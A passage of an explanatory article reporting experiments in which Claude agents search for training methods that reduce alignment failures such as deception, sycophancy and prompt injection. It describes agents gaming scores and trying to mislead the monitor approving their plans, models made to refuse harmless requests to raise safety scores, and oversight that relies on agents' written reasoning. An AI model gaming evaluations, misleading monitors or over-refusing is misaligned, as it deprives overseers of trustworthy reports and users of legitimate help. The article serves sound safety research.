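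| Jailbreaks | 67% | A kind of jailbreak the agents had not worked on |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Cases under a regulation kept out of the search |
| Power seeking | 41% | Text adventures kept out of the search |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
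| Sycophancy | 26% | Conversations in which the user assumes something false |

A method with a low overall score can still improve a lot on some benchmarks. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on a test of whether the model's feedback flatters the user and 33% on a test of its judgements about people's behaviour. The geometric mean across the benchmarks was 26%, so the method must have closed less than a tenth of the gap on the remaining one.

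### Tests the agents did not optimize

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Each held-out benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents worked on, but in a different setting. For deception, the mechanism was lying under pressure. Chen and colleagues treat lying on instruction as a separate mechanism, so a good held-out result does not show that a method would also reduce this kind of lying.

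The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The largest had 14 billion parameters, which is still small.

The researchers had chosen those methods by taking the leaders on each leaderboard and picking the one with the best held-out score. Because they had used that score for selection, they ran their final check with a different test, Petri. Petri is an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, trying to draw out a particular fault. Another model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. For jailbreaks, a clear refusal gets 1, and concrete help with a harmful request gets 8 or more. The researchers ran audits with one, three and five turns of conversation, and the trained models did better than the untrained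 ones on almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

For two failures, they also audited methods lower on the leaderboard. The table gives the audit scores after three turns, where lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
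| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Audit scores made almost all of their gains by the middle of the leaderboard and barely changed from there to the top, while benchmark scores kept rising. On deception, the top method did no better than the mid-ranked one, and a method near the bottom made the model worse than no training.

The two failures also differ in how well the benchmarks predicted the audit. The prompt injection winner closed 79% of the benchmark gap and about 86% of the distance to a perfect audit score. The deception winner closed 82% of the benchmark gap but only about 28% of the distance to a perfect audit score. The benchmark and audit scales aren't equivalent, but the benchmark results alone would have suggested that the agents had done about equally well on both failures.

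The flat part of these results looks like the top of the over-optimization curve that Gao and colleagues found for reward models, but Chen and colleagues note that four methods per failure are too few to tell. Optimizing the benchmarks further may not improve generalization, or small models may be unable to become much safer in 30 minutes of training. Returns may also be continuing at a slower rate that this test was too coarse to detect.

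The audit is also weaker because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and another Claude model devised the methods. If Claude models tend to overlook the same faults, the audit would miss some of what the agents missed.

### One benchmark is too few

Chen and colleagues tested how much the variety of benchmarks mattered by giving some teams only one. On prompt injection, a team closed 70.9% of the gap on its single benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had never seen, its winning method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed it by 2.0%, respectively. The method also closed 69.4% of the gap on the held-out test of tool-using agents, but the researchers omit this success when they summarise the result as showing that a single benchmark does not lead to a generalizable method.

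Chen and colleagues repeated the test on jailbreaks with three larger teams. The teams proposed 1,188 methods in all, and each team raised the score on its own benchmark. On refusal benchmarks that the teams had not seen, the average change from the three winning methods was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that agents should work on as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to tell beforehand which ones will lead to methods that generalize.

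This is the clearest evidence from either experiment on the transfer premise. The gains carried over to every held-out test when the agents optimised several benchmarks, but mostly did not when they optimised only one. The agents and the kind of compute were the same in both cases, so the metric made the difference. But someone had to find or build those benchmarks first. For each one, the researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand to check that the labels were right and that the test drew out the intended behaviour.

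### Refusing more, and other costs

The jailbreak teams also showed how a model can look safer by becoming less useful. The researchers disqualified methods that made a trained model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the disqualified methods typically closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case, a model's rate of complying with harmless requests fell to 0.06, below the minimum of 0.58.

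The same thing happened on bigger models. Chen and colleagues had 12 agents work for a week on GLM-4, a 32-billion-parameter model, and another 12 on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agents had to improve ten kinds of behaviour together, including some that were not among the original ten, such as child safety and emotional reliance on the model. The score came from Petri audits of 548 conversations each, and was the geometric mean of the gains on the behaviours that improved, multiplied by the share of the ten that improved. Closing half the gap on one behaviour and none on the others would score 0.05, whereas closing a fifth of the gap on all ten would score 0.2.

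The best acceptable method scored 21.6% on the smaller of the two models and 38.7% on the larger. Average audit scores fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger. Fixing one behaviour seldom made another much worse, and every behaviour ended up better than in the untrained model.

The agents could have scored much higher by making the model refuse more. The highest-scoring method on GLM-4 reached 48.0% and beat the eventual winner on nine of the ten behaviours, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections, and the winner only just passed the refusal check. Without that check, the search would have selected a less helpful model with a higher safety score. The researchers added the check only because they had foreseen this shortcut.

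Chen and colleagues were less strict about general ability. A method failed their check if its 95% confidence interval on any of three capability benchmarks lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 or 300 questions per benchmark, this catches only drops of at least about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow precise instructions fell in the tests on all ten alignment failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop could be noise on its own, but if the methods had no effect, ten drops out of ten would happen only about once in a thousand tries, so the decline is probably real. That figure is rough because the ten tests use the same questions. Chen and colleagues say that their check rules out a collapse in capability but does not certify that capability is unchanged. Their abstract originally said that the methods worked "while preserving general capability". The retitled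 version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, adds the word "largely".

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The participants had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The team implemented their 30 ideas, trained each one three times and scored it in the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

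Anthropic gives the example of deception, where the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs and the human proposals closed an average of 20%. The best methods were much closer, with the agents' best 20% ahead of the best human one, according to Anthropic.

The people had a much harder task, because they could not run experiments. A method that improves two benchmarks and slightly worsens a third scores zero under the geometric mean, and only someone who sees the scores can fix that. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at leading laboratories might have had stronger ideas.

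The experiment does show that agents can test ideas cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPU, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. On deception, the best human and agent ideas were similar. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it was told.

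Starting the agents from a human idea did not help either. They did about as well in 30 runs with one as in 30 runs without. In another test, the researchers gave the five agents on a team five different human ideas, but within about 20 methods the team's methods were no more varied than those of other teams. In the April experiment, by contrast, different starting points helped a great deal. In August all the agents had read the same survey of published methods, which may be why they converged. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

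This convergence resembles the narrowing that Koch and Peterson described in human research, though here it took days. When the researchers accepted only proposals that a judge model rated as surprising, benchmark scores were as good or better. In the audits, however, the surprising method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

### Cheating under closer supervision

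After the runs, a monitoring system built on Claude models read all 1,601 records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each suspicious case. It confirmed cheating in 39 records, or 2.4% of the total. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery" in its reasoning. In ten, the agent built training data to imitate a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that had to approve its plan. Some cases fall into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a winning method.

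These figures are more reassuring than the April results, probably because the agents had no access to test questions and the monitor read their code before training began. But the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitors recognised. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the work of other copies of itself and relied partly on what the agents wrote down. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

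### A weaker model training a stronger one

In the last part of the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some training on alignment-related examples but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after the full training, had closed 72%. The best set contained about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic describes this approach as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

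The comparison is less impressive than those two percentages suggest. Sonnet 5 was optimising directly for this audit, whereas Anthropic's training has to cover far more than ten failures. The result is for one model on the test that guided the search, and Chen and colleagues say it doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than the model it was training, at 156 against 158 on Epoch AI's capability index, so the experiment gives little evidence of how a much weaker supervisor would do.

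This result is still more encouraging for production models than the half-point gain in April. This time the researchers let the agent search on the production model itself, using an audit that measured the behaviour they wanted to change. In April they had applied to a production model a method that agents had found on much smaller models.

### What neither experiment tested

Both experiments needed a computable score. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, and they note that agents have no score to improve when a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it. Anthropic mentions political bias as one example of an unmeasured fault. The paper suggests training a model to forecast which failures the next generation of AI systems will have, and building tests automatically from a few examples of a newly discovered fault. Neither exists yet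 in a form the agents could use.

The scores are also only proxies, and the researchers did not check whether the gains last through further training. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on such failures, and worry that capabilities will improve faster because feedback on them is easier to get. Both experiments use problems that can be scored, so neither tests Bowkis and colleagues' worry about mistakes that nobody would notice.

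Anthropic published the code for both experiments, but no independent replication was known by early October 2026. Outside studies of research agents allow a rough comparison between work with a score and work without one. For each of 25 scientific tasks, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave agents a paper, its code and data, a metric to improve, eight GPUs and 12 hours. The agents made measurable gains, mostly through better engineering rather than scientific reasoning. That fits the August experiment, in which the agents mainly refined methods from the literature.

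Agents have done worse when they had to judge what counted as a good result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. They managed all the engineering, but reviewers criticised one paper for relying on hand-picked traits and a "potentially circular measure", and the other for offering no original positive contribution. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three leading agents across 13 areas of computer science and found that weak experimental rigour was their biggest failing. Some agents fabricated results, and all their papers fell well short of what the best conferences accept.

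These studies used different agents on different problems, so they can't isolate the effect of having a score. They do suggest that agents are currently much better at running experiments than at deciding what an experiment should measure.
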